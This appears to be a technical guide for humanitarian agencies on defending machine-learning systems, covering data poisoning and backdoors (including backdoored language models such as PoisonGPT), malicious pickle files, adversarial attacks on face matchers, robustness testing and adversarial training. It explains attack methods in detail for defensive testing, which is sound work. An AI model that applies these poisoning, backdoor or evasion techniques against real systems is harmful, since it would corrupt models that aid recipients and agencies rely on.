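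An attacker who publishes a model can tamper with it directly, without having to slip records into someone else's training data. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, described in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, researchers used a technique for editing single facts in a model's parameters to make the open-source model GPT-J give false answers on chosen subjects. They then put the altered model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to show that people might download it unsuspectingly. A malicious publisher can also poison as much of the training data as they like. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most defences on data in which 5% or less of the examples were poisoned, a limit that is realistic for an outsider but not for whoever trains the model.

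A downloaded model file can be dangerous even if the model's parameters are fine. Many models come in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file. A malicious file can therefore run any program with the permissions of the person who opened it, and that program can read the registration database if the person can.

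An attacker can also tamper with libraries, the ready-made software that training depends on. Training uses random numbers to split the data, order the records and set the starting parameters. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes what an attacker could do by tampering with the generator that supplies these numbers. An attacker who chooses the order of the training records can plant a backdoor without changing any of them. Controlling which parts of the network are randomly switched off during training lets an attacker make the model neglect some classes. An attacker who can predict the noise that a privacy method adds may be able to reconstruct private training data.

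Some of these weaknesses exist without any attacker. Prabhu and colleagues found machine-learning software that started its random-number generator from a fixed piece of text or from the computer's clock, which makes the numbers easier to predict.

### Checks, in the order to run them

Checking **provenance and signatures** is the easiest defence. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A publisher can confirm the hash with a digital signature, made using a secret key. An agency should record the source and hash of every dataset, model file and library on arrival, and compare the hashes again before training or installing anything. This can reveal that somebody swapped or altered a file along the way, but not whether the publisher is honest, since the makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their model too.

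The **safetensors file format** holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so loading it does not run code from the file. If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated computer that has no network connection and no personal data. Conversion does not remove any backdoor in the parameters. Some models also come with separate Python scripts, which are as risky as a pickle file if staff allow them to run.

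**Outlier filtering** looks for training records that differ from the rest. In the household example, it would easily catch the five families with 30 calls and no spending, but it could miss five that make 3 calls. Activation clustering, a method for networks, passes every record through the trained model and groups the records under each label by the numbers they produce in its later layers. Images with a trigger often form a separate group, because the network recognises them by the trigger rather than their content. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and that some of them failed against correctly labelled poison in malware detection. Watching the training process does not replace filtering, because in the SilentCall runs the training loss did not show whether the model had learned a backdoor.

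Filtering can also do harm. An unusual record in humanitarian data may belong to a widow with eleven dependants, and deleting it makes the model worse for families like hers. A person should therefore check outliers.

Random checks can also help detect forged training records. If 250 of 50,000 records are forged, a random sample of 500 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. With 90 forged records, the chance is 60%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the reviewer must also recognise the forgery.

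**Trigger search** examines the finished model. Neural Cleanse, the first method of this kind, asks for each label *k* what is the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. It searches for a mask *m*, which selects the pixels to replace, and a pattern *t* to put there:

minimise over *m* and *t*: average loss( *f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*t*), *k* ) + λ|*m*|

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an ordinary image, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The method assumes a fixed patch, so it can miss a trigger that moves or changes with the image. A face matcher that outputs embeddings has no list of labels to search through, so a tester would have to look for a patch that pushes the embeddings of one person's photographs apart or brings those of different people together.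 A simpler test is to photograph volunteers with and without sunglasses, earrings and headscarves and compare the match scores.

The search is harder with language models. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which would not stand out in a log. Standard capability tests do not help, because the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest size after initial training). Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out only the kinds of trigger it covered.

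An agency cannot rely on any single detection rate, because each rate applies only to the type of trigger and the share of poisoned data in the test that produced it. When an agency downloads a model, it does not know what type of trigger the model might contain or what share of its training data, if any, was poisoned.

**Retraining from a trusted base** is the main remedy when an agency suspects tampering. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data takes fewer resources but may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored detector of American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When they first strengthened the connections that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

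Recent results conflict on whether further training removes a backdoor from a language model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, later training on clean preference data (examples of which of two answers people prefer) deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training and it made almost no difference. Their backdoor was introduced during initial training and involved a different behaviour, and it is hard to say which difference mattered. Until that is clearer, an agency should not rely on fine-tuning to clean a model. It should start again from a base model it has better reason to trust and leave out the suspect records, because training on them again will restore the backdoor.

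**Certified bounds** guarantee mathematically that a limited number of forged records cannot change an answer. One method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Each added forged record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, an attacker needs to add at least (*a* − *b*)/2 forged records to produce a tie.

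The guarantee is sound, but it requires many models. To withstand 250 forged records, the agency needs at least 501 models, even if all of them agree. If 50,000 records are split among them, each model trains on about 100, which is far too few for most tasks. The method makes more sense against an attacker who can add only five or ten records. It also assumes that the rest of the data is trustworthy and gives no protection against a tampered training library.

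### Records altered before any check

Most of these defences assume that the data was correct at first and that someone changed it later, but data gathered in the field may be false from the start. An enumerator who is tired or afraid of a checkpoint may invent interviews. A local partner may add relatives to a list, and an authority may order staff to leave out families it regards as disloyal. If the enumerator's tablet signs each record, the signature proves that the record came from that tablet, but not that the interview took place.

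The same people often collect a model's training data and its test data. Suppose a local authority tells enumerators to record more livestock for one ethnic group than its families own. An aid agency's poverty model trained on the survey will score these families as too well off to need help. If the agency tests the model on records held back from the same survey, the model will appear accurate because those records also contain the false livestock counts. To find the problem, the agency needs a smaller test set gathered by people who do not answer to that authority.

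The agency can also send someone else to repeat a random selection of interviews. If an enumerator invented 20 of 100 interviews, repeating 10 of them has a 90% chance of including at least one false one. If only 2 are false, the chance is 19%. Repeat interviews are therefore likely to catch an enumerator who invents many interviews to avoid work, but will probably miss a few forgeries aimed at particular families. To catch those, the agency can let families see and correct their records, and compare refusals between groups after the programme starts.

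Comparing enumerators' reports costs less because it needs no travel. If one enumerator reports far fewer children or far more livestock than colleagues working in the same villages, a supervisor should ask why. The agency can make this possible by storing the enumerator, place, time and original answers with each record, and adding every later change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. If the model is later found to be wrong about a group, staff can trace the error to a source and retrain the model without that source's data.

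These precautions can put the people involved at risk. A log that names enumerators could expose them to an armed group, and a second visit may draw attention to a family that has reason to avoid it. The agency should store enumerators' names separately from the training data, with separate access permissions. If a return visit could endanger someone, the agency should accept weaker evidence about the data and rely less on the model when deciding who gets help.

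## Testing a model with adversarial examples

A face matcher can pass every check on its file and training data and still fail to link two photographs of the same man because somebody has edited one of them. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this weakness because it doesn't use photographs chosen to cause errors. Testers therefore attack the model themselves and measure its robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs it still gets right. This figure is meaningful only alongside the perturbation limit *r* and the attacks they tried.

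In most image tests, *r* is the most that each colour value of a pixel can change, where values range from 0 to 1. With *r* = 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which people rarely notice.

### Computing an adversarial example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. For a small change δ to an input *x*, the loss is approximately

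L(*x* + δ) ≈ L(*x*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢδᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to input value *i*. The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δᵢ between −*r* and *r*. Each term depends on only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose them separately, taking *r* where the slope is positive and −*r* where it is negative. This gives

*x′* = *x* + *r* · sign(∇ₓL)

and raises the loss by about *r* × Σ|*g*ᵢ|. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

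For a linear score the formula is exact. Take a model that multiplies each of 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) by a weight, adds the products, and answers "match" if the total is above zero. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.001 and *r* is 8/255. Moving every input by *r* in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

(8/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

which turns a score of −2 into +2.7. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If every weight is 0.001 or −0.001 and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the pushes largely cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.012. The number of inputs matters too, because with only 784 of them the attack would shift the score by just 0.02.

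Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers had suspected. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which their attack raised to 99% with *r* = 0.25. A neural network trained on all ten digits misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score is not evidence that an input is genuine.

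The same method works on a face matcher, with a different loss. To hide an earlier registration, the attacker increases the distance between the embeddings of the new and old photographs. To pose as somebody else, the attacker reduces the distance between the new photograph's embedding and that person's.

In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the loop:

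1. Start from a random image within *r* of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than *r* from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2, for example 1,000 times.

Testers often run the whole loop from several starting points, because a single run can get stuck.

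The Carlini-Wagner attack finds the smallest change that causes an error by maximising the loss minus λ times the size of the change, and searching over λ. PGD shows how many images the model still classifies correctly at one value of *r*, while Carlini-Wagner estimates how far each image is from an error. This distance is more useful to a tester who doesn't yet know which *r* matters.

### Attacks without the parameters

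An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can craft adversarial examples on a substitute model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used 800 queries to train substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google. The Amazon model then misclassified 96.19% of the examples, and the Google model 88.94%. Those services are long out of date, and transfer is often less reliable. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training started from different random parameters.

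Adversarial examples transfer better when the substitute model closely resembles the target, as when the target is based on an open-source face matcher and the substitute is the public version. Some examples also transfer between models with less in common. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a single pattern computed on one model that analyses tissue images also reduced accuracy in six other models whose parameters the attack had not used.

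If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can find an adversarial image by trial and error. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts with vertical stripes that raise or lower the colours by an amount *r*. It then changes one randomly placed square at a time, using smaller squares over time, and keeps each change that narrows the gap between the right answer's score and the runner-up's. Against three standard image classifiers with *r* = 0.05, the attack took an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries per success and failed on at most 0.3% of images. On the weakest model the median was one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough.

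The standard attack on systems that return only a label is HopSkipJump, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019). *Back in Black* (2021) explains its steps. The attacker adds noise to an image until the label changes, then searches between the noisy image and the original for the point where the label flips. The attacker queries the system around that point to estimate the gradient, and uses the estimate to find an image closer to the original that still gets the wrong label. Such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which a service that logs queries could notice.

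That protection is weakening. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, chose better starting patterns and needed only 10 to 20 queries on commercial image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. Blacklight, a defence that looks for runs of similar queries, never detected their attack. However, they counted any wrong label as a success, so mistaking one breed of dog for another would count. Avoiding a face match is a similarly easy goal, since any result except a match will do, but passing as one particular person is harder.

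An applicant at a registration desk might learn only whether the agency accepted him, and he would have to return for each new query. Even 20 visits would look odd. A transfer attack requires no visits before the real attempt, so an agency that photographs applicants in person should test transfer attacks first. An agency that accepts uploaded photographs should also test attacks that use only the model's labels.

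### Setting up the test

A tester should first write down the claim to be tested, such as "With full knowledge of the model, and changes of at most 4/255 per colour value, an attacker cannot make the matcher miss more than 10% of true pairs." This claim specifies *r*, how to measure the change, the attacker's access and what counts as success. Without these details, nobody can compare the result with another test or show that it is wrong.

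An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, PGD breaks 500 of those, and Square Attack breaks only 100, none of which PGD broke. Robust accuracy is then 30%, but a tester who ran only Square Attack would have measured 80%.

Many testers overestimate a model's robustness because they choose poor settings for PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to avoid this. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image. One of the PGD versions uses a different loss because, when a model is extremely confident, the computer can round the gradient of the usual loss to zero, so PGD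 stops moving and the model looks robust.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers that claimed robustness. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They call AutoAttack a minimal test, which is the right way to use it. It must be changed to test a face matcher, because its alternative loss compares the scores of at least four possible answers and a matcher only decides whether two faces match. A tester can use the similarity score minus the cut-off as the loss instead.

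The tester also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for the model's defences. If the system compresses photographs, removes noise or rejects suspicious images, the attack has to get through those steps as well. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists warning signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. Each sign is a difference between the test results and what a working attack should produce.

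| Check | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare PGD with the one-step attack | PGD succeeds more often | The one-step attack does better |
| Compare attacks with and without the parameters | Knowing the parameters helps | Attacks that use only queries do better |
| Remove the limit on changes | Every attack succeeds | Some images still survive |
| Try 100,000 or more random changes within *r* | They find nothing that PGD missed | Random changes succeed where PGD failed |
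| Increase *r* | Success rises | Success stays flat |

In the third check, the attacker can change the photograph without limit, even replacing it with a grey square or another person's face. If the model still appears to resist, the attack is faulty. Passing all five checks does not prove that the attack is strong, but a tester who skips them may report a bug in the attack as a successful defence.

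### Defences that failed a second test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, which stops PGD from finding adversarial examples but does not remove them. Some cleaned each image with a step that had no usable gradient. The researchers ran this step as normal but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Their attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh.

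By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence also tried adaptive attacks on it. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which their inventors had tested this way, and broke every one. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to the image made the output change abruptly. Its inventors had claimed 50.0% accuracy at *r* = 8/255, after running attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the abrupt changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

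Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to images, on the theory that the model's scores would change more for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from one class and altered a second image, from a different class, until the model gave it nearly the same scores as the first and those scores were stable under noise. The detector caught none of these attacks.

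A third defence was so random that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the same unaltered picture until the model misclassified it. If the errors are independent, 7 to 14 tries give about an even chance of success. An aid agency could create the same weakness by letting applicants retake a photograph as often as they like.

Rigorous testing is harder still for language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have not solved even the simple problem of small changes to images, where everyone agrees on what an error is. With a language model, testers first have to decide what counts as a harmful answer, and they often leave this to another language model, which makes mistakes. Gradients are less useful for text because words can't be changed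 by tiny amounts, and people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. Companies also update their models without notice, so someone repeating a test may be attacking a different system.

This argument applies fully to general-purpose chatbots but only partly to a case-file assistant. An agency can plant a fictional woman's address in the files and check whether the assistant reveals it to someone who should not see it. This defines failure clearly, but the tester still can't know whether a better attacker would have succeeded. Defining failure and ruling out a better attack are both less difficult with a face matcher, so there is less excuse for a poor test.

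### Results from edited image files

Most published success rates come from digital trials, in which the attacker edits the file that the model reads. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) ran AutoAttack with *r* = 4/255 on models for five kinds of medical image. The attack made ordinary models get every answer wrong, reducing their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) to 0%. Models trained on adversarial examples kept between 57% and 74%. In the pneumonia test, one of these models scored 83.7% on unaltered images and 73.9% under attack.

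Models that answer questions about medical images are vulnerable too. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) found that PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of models with ordinary fine-tuning to about 25%. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack that transfers to commercial models whose parameters are secret. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been replaced, the attack scored 0.408 on a measure of attack success, compared with 0.274 for an earlier method. It scored 0.672 on the open model InternVL.

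These figures show how fragile the models are, but not how likely a clinic is to be attacked. Somebody who can edit an X-ray between the scanner and the model may also be able to edit the diagnosis directly, without having to fool the model. Success rates also leave out the size of the change to the image and the attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested seven attacks on seven medical-image models and concluded that testers should report both as well.

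The evidence on satellite damage mapping is less direct. The European Union's Copernicus emergency service produces damage maps within a few hours of a disaster, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes efforts to automatically grade buildings from undamaged to destroyed. An error could send a relief convoy to the wrong district. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) reviews successful digital attacks on models that read optical and radar satellite images, and physical attacks on object detection from drones. Success rates from those tasks would not carry over to a model that grades damage, so an agency would have to test its own model. The tests should include physical changes, such as tarpaulins or paint on roofs, because an armed group can make these without breaking into the mapping service's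 computers.

### Results from physical trials

In a physical trial, the attacker changes the person or object and a camera takes the picture. The attack has to work despite changes in lighting, angle and distance.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) put computed patterns on volunteers' faces. The patterns moved the typical similarity score noticeably towards the cut-off, but not always far enough to cause an error. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would no longer unlock their phones. The same kind of failure would help someone trying to register twice, because the system would not recognise him.

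A patch can have a stronger effect. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) developed one without using the target model's parameters. In most of the video frames it presents, the system matched the wearer's face more closely to unrelated people than to the wearer. Neither result shows how often applicants would get past an aid agency's checks. Most clerks would also ask an applicant to remove a visible patch or wash off painted stripes.

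Infrared cameras raise a different problem because a material can look ordinary to a clerk but unusual in an infrared image. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) tested patches that exploit this difference on four infrared models, in digital trials and with volunteers. All four models identified every face correctly before the attack. Without such a baseline, a tester could mistake a model's ordinary errors for successful attacks.

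### Testing what an applicant can actually do

Practitioners have long doubted that real attackers would make small changes to pixels. *Ares* (2022) describes a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but respondents said that the subject "looks futuristic". An applicant in front of a clerk's camera cannot set pixel values and has no reason to keep the change below 8/255. Someone who changes his phone use to qualify for aid has no such limit either.

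Rando and colleagues call robustness to small changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for security. This is about right if applicants upload photographs, but such robustness is not necessary at a desk with a supervised camera, because nobody there can submit an edited file. The digital test is still a cheap way to compare two matchers before buying one, but an agency cannot use it to predict how many duplicate registrations will get through.

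To find that out, the agency has to test the whole process. For a supervised desk, it can recruit paid volunteers who are not aid recipients and register them in a separate test database. The volunteers then try to register again, with the cameras, clerks and cut-offs that the agency uses in the field. They should start with simple tricks, such as turning their heads, squinting, or wearing make-up, glasses or scarves. Later they can wear patterns computed on the public base model. Some should return undisguised, to measure how often the matcher misses people who aren't trying to fool it.

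An attempt succeeds only if the second registration goes through. With the cut-offs in WFP's SCOPE system, a disguise that lowers a score from 150 to 120 sends the pair to a human adjudicator. The score has to fall below 96 to avoid review. A trial that records only the software's decision would not distinguish between these two outcomes, and it would also miss cases where a clerk notices painted stripes.

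Small trials leave much uncertainty. If none of 60 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. The agency should also report results separately for groups whose faces the matcher may handle differently, including women who wear headscarves, because an average could hide a trick that works well for one group.

A larger register also produces more false matches per search. If a matcher wrongly links one pair of strangers in a million, searching a million records will produce about one false match per applicant. To keep adjudicators' work manageable, the agency may require a higher score to flag a pair, which makes a match easier to avoid. *Adversarial Camouflage* suggests for a related reason that its patterns might work better in very large searches, such as those in India's Aadhaar identity system, though it did not test this.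 The trial should therefore use the cut-offs set for the full register, even if the test database holds only a few hundred volunteers.

If applicants upload photographs, the tester should send adversarial images through the real upload form, because resizing and compression may destroy the adversarial change. The tester should design the images to survive both, as an adaptive attacker would, and stay within any limit on accounts or attempts. If the attack succeeds within that limit, the agency can lower the limit, require a photograph taken by a clerk, or choose a different matcher, and then repeat the test.

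## Hardening a model against adversarial examples

If a matcher fails its tests, the agency can try to make the model harder to fool. Adversarial training, in which the model is trained on images altered to fool it, has withstood strong attacks on image classifiers better than any other general method. Mathematical certificates offer firmer guarantees, but only against very small changes to the input. Neither method helps much if applicants can change their appearance or behaviour freely.

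### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ: L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ *r*

Here *f* is the model with parameters θ, *y* is the correct label of image *x*, and δ is the attacker's change. The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer solves the outer one. In practice, the training program alternates between them:

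1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image, usually for 10 steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels, with respect to the parameters.
4. Move the parameters one step in the direction that reduces this loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the model has changed.

Most of the extra computation is in step 2. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

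Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a model has to tell two classes apart using one strong clue and 1,000 weak ones. The strong clue moves one input value by 0.3, up for one class and down for the other. Each weak clue moves a different value by 0.02. Every value also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that adds up the weak clues is right 99.9% of the time, because the random variation mostly cancels out. But an attacker who can change each value by up to *r* = 8/255, or about 0.031, can more than reverse every weak clue, and accuracy drops to about 4%. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 93% of the time on ordinary images and 91% under attack. Adversarial training pushes a model towards the strong clue, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

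### How far adversarial training has come

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack known to its maintainers. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with *r* = 8/255. On 2 April 2026 it included these results:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
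| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The newest RobustBench entries dated from 2024. The best defended model scored only about one percentage point lower on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than the undefended model, but it was also trained on 300 million computer-generated images. The best undefended models now get almost every ordinary CIFAR-10 image right, and the defended model trails them by about six points. With 100 classes instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench gets 75.22% of ordinary images right and 42.66% under attack.

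To find out whether more data and computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the results with a formula:

L = A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β + E

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images.

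Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, which one such processor could do in about four weeks at the same rate. The estimate is very rough because it extends a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could make it obsolete. It is still good evidence that just applying more computing power to the current method will not solve the problem.

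In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the attacked images at about 90%, because the attack had altered roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. It is therefore fairer to compare the best model's 73.71% with about 90% than with 100%.

None of these percentages carries over to a face matcher, which does a different task on much larger images. Adversarial training also protects against a particular kind of change. Training with *r* = 8/255 prepares a model for slight changes to every pixel, whereas glasses or a painted stripe change a few pixels a great deal. The loss of ordinary accuracy affects every honest applicant. If it led to errors for one more applicant in 100, a register of 200,000 people would have 2,000 extra errors, while the training might stop only a handful of cheats. Adversarial training can also make a model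 reveal more about who was in its training data.

### Certifying an answer with noisy copies

Surviving every known attack does not prove that a model will survive the next one. Randomised smoothing gives a proof for each input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set it out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model classifies each copy, and the system returns the most common answer. From the votes, it also computes *p*, a cautious lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If *p* is above one half, no change shorter than

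R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies to one that overlaps the original. After a change of length *d*, the winner's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves it at 91% or more, and it cannot fall to one half until *d* reaches 1.16. This bound holds however the attacker finds the change, so nobody has to guess which attack is strongest.

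The certificate takes many predictions. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the system needs 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. The model must also work on very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the typical noise is half the distance from black to white, so a downloaded face matcher would probably fail unless its training included such images.

An R of 1.16 is also a small distance for an image. R limits the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly moves each value by less than one of its 255 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps gives a length of about 12. Glasses that change 5% of the values by 0.3 of their range give a length of 26, far more than the certificate covers.

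Smoothing can certify a wrong answer, for example when a matcher mistakes two sisters for the same woman. The certificate also gives no protection against a backdoor already in the model. It covers only the photograph the system has just processed, so the next applicant's photograph may get a much smaller R or none.

Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on a network's possible outputs. A 2020 model on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at *r* = 8/255, and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried is 32.64%, so the proven figure is almost exact. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, which is too few for an agency to use it.

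### Cleaning inputs and detecting attacks

Some defences try to remove the attacker's changes before the model processes an image (purification), or to detect altered images and reject them. Both approaches appeal to an agency that uses a downloaded model, because they don't require retraining it. However, adaptive attacks by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues showed that neither approach has a good record.

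More recent additions to trained models have had similar trouble. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an operation into a finished network that suppresses small deviations from the average in its internal values. This cleans what the network computes instead of the image itself. RobustBench lists the results for two CIFAR-10 models and one CIFAR-100 model, before and after an attack that took the operation into account:

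| Model | Without MeanSparse | With it, standard attack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| *Robust Principles*, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and the model ended up slightly below where it had started. Another defence on RobustBench added a block to an adversarially trained network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When testers also tried adversarial examples computed on the original network, the score fell to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the original network scored alone.

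When few applicants cheat, a detector can flag many more honest people than cheats. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants submit adversarial photographs, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of honest photographs. Staff then have to question about 100 honest people to find 9 cheats. If the cheats learn how the detector works, they may all get through, and staff will still have to question the 100 honest people.

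### Applicants who change their behaviour

Applicants can change a poverty scorer's inputs by behaving differently, without anybody editing a file. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite research in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to report 16% fewer of them in a follow-up survey. Keeping the scoring rule secret may not help for long. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved loans, then taken $30,000 in a day.

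The same researchers ran an experiment in Nairobi to see whether a rule could allow for such behaviour in advance (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings for every incoming call. This let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

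Their model of an applicant is simple. Someone who would normally send *x*₀ texts a week gains β for each additional text but bears a cost of ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)² for departing from habit. The best choice is

*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*

The standard rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent. With an estimated *c* of 0.035 for texts, the model predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer a week. The rule also paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but calls were harder to change, with a *c* of 0.48, so the predicted increase is only 1.3 calls a week.

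If everyone responded equally, a single adjustment to everyone's score would correct for it. But people differ, and participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. The robust method therefore chooses the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded to it, where *y* is the payment each person should get and α is a constant:

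min over α and β: average of (*y* − α − β(*x*₀ + β/*c*))²

For income, it cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate, and kept most of the weight on calls.

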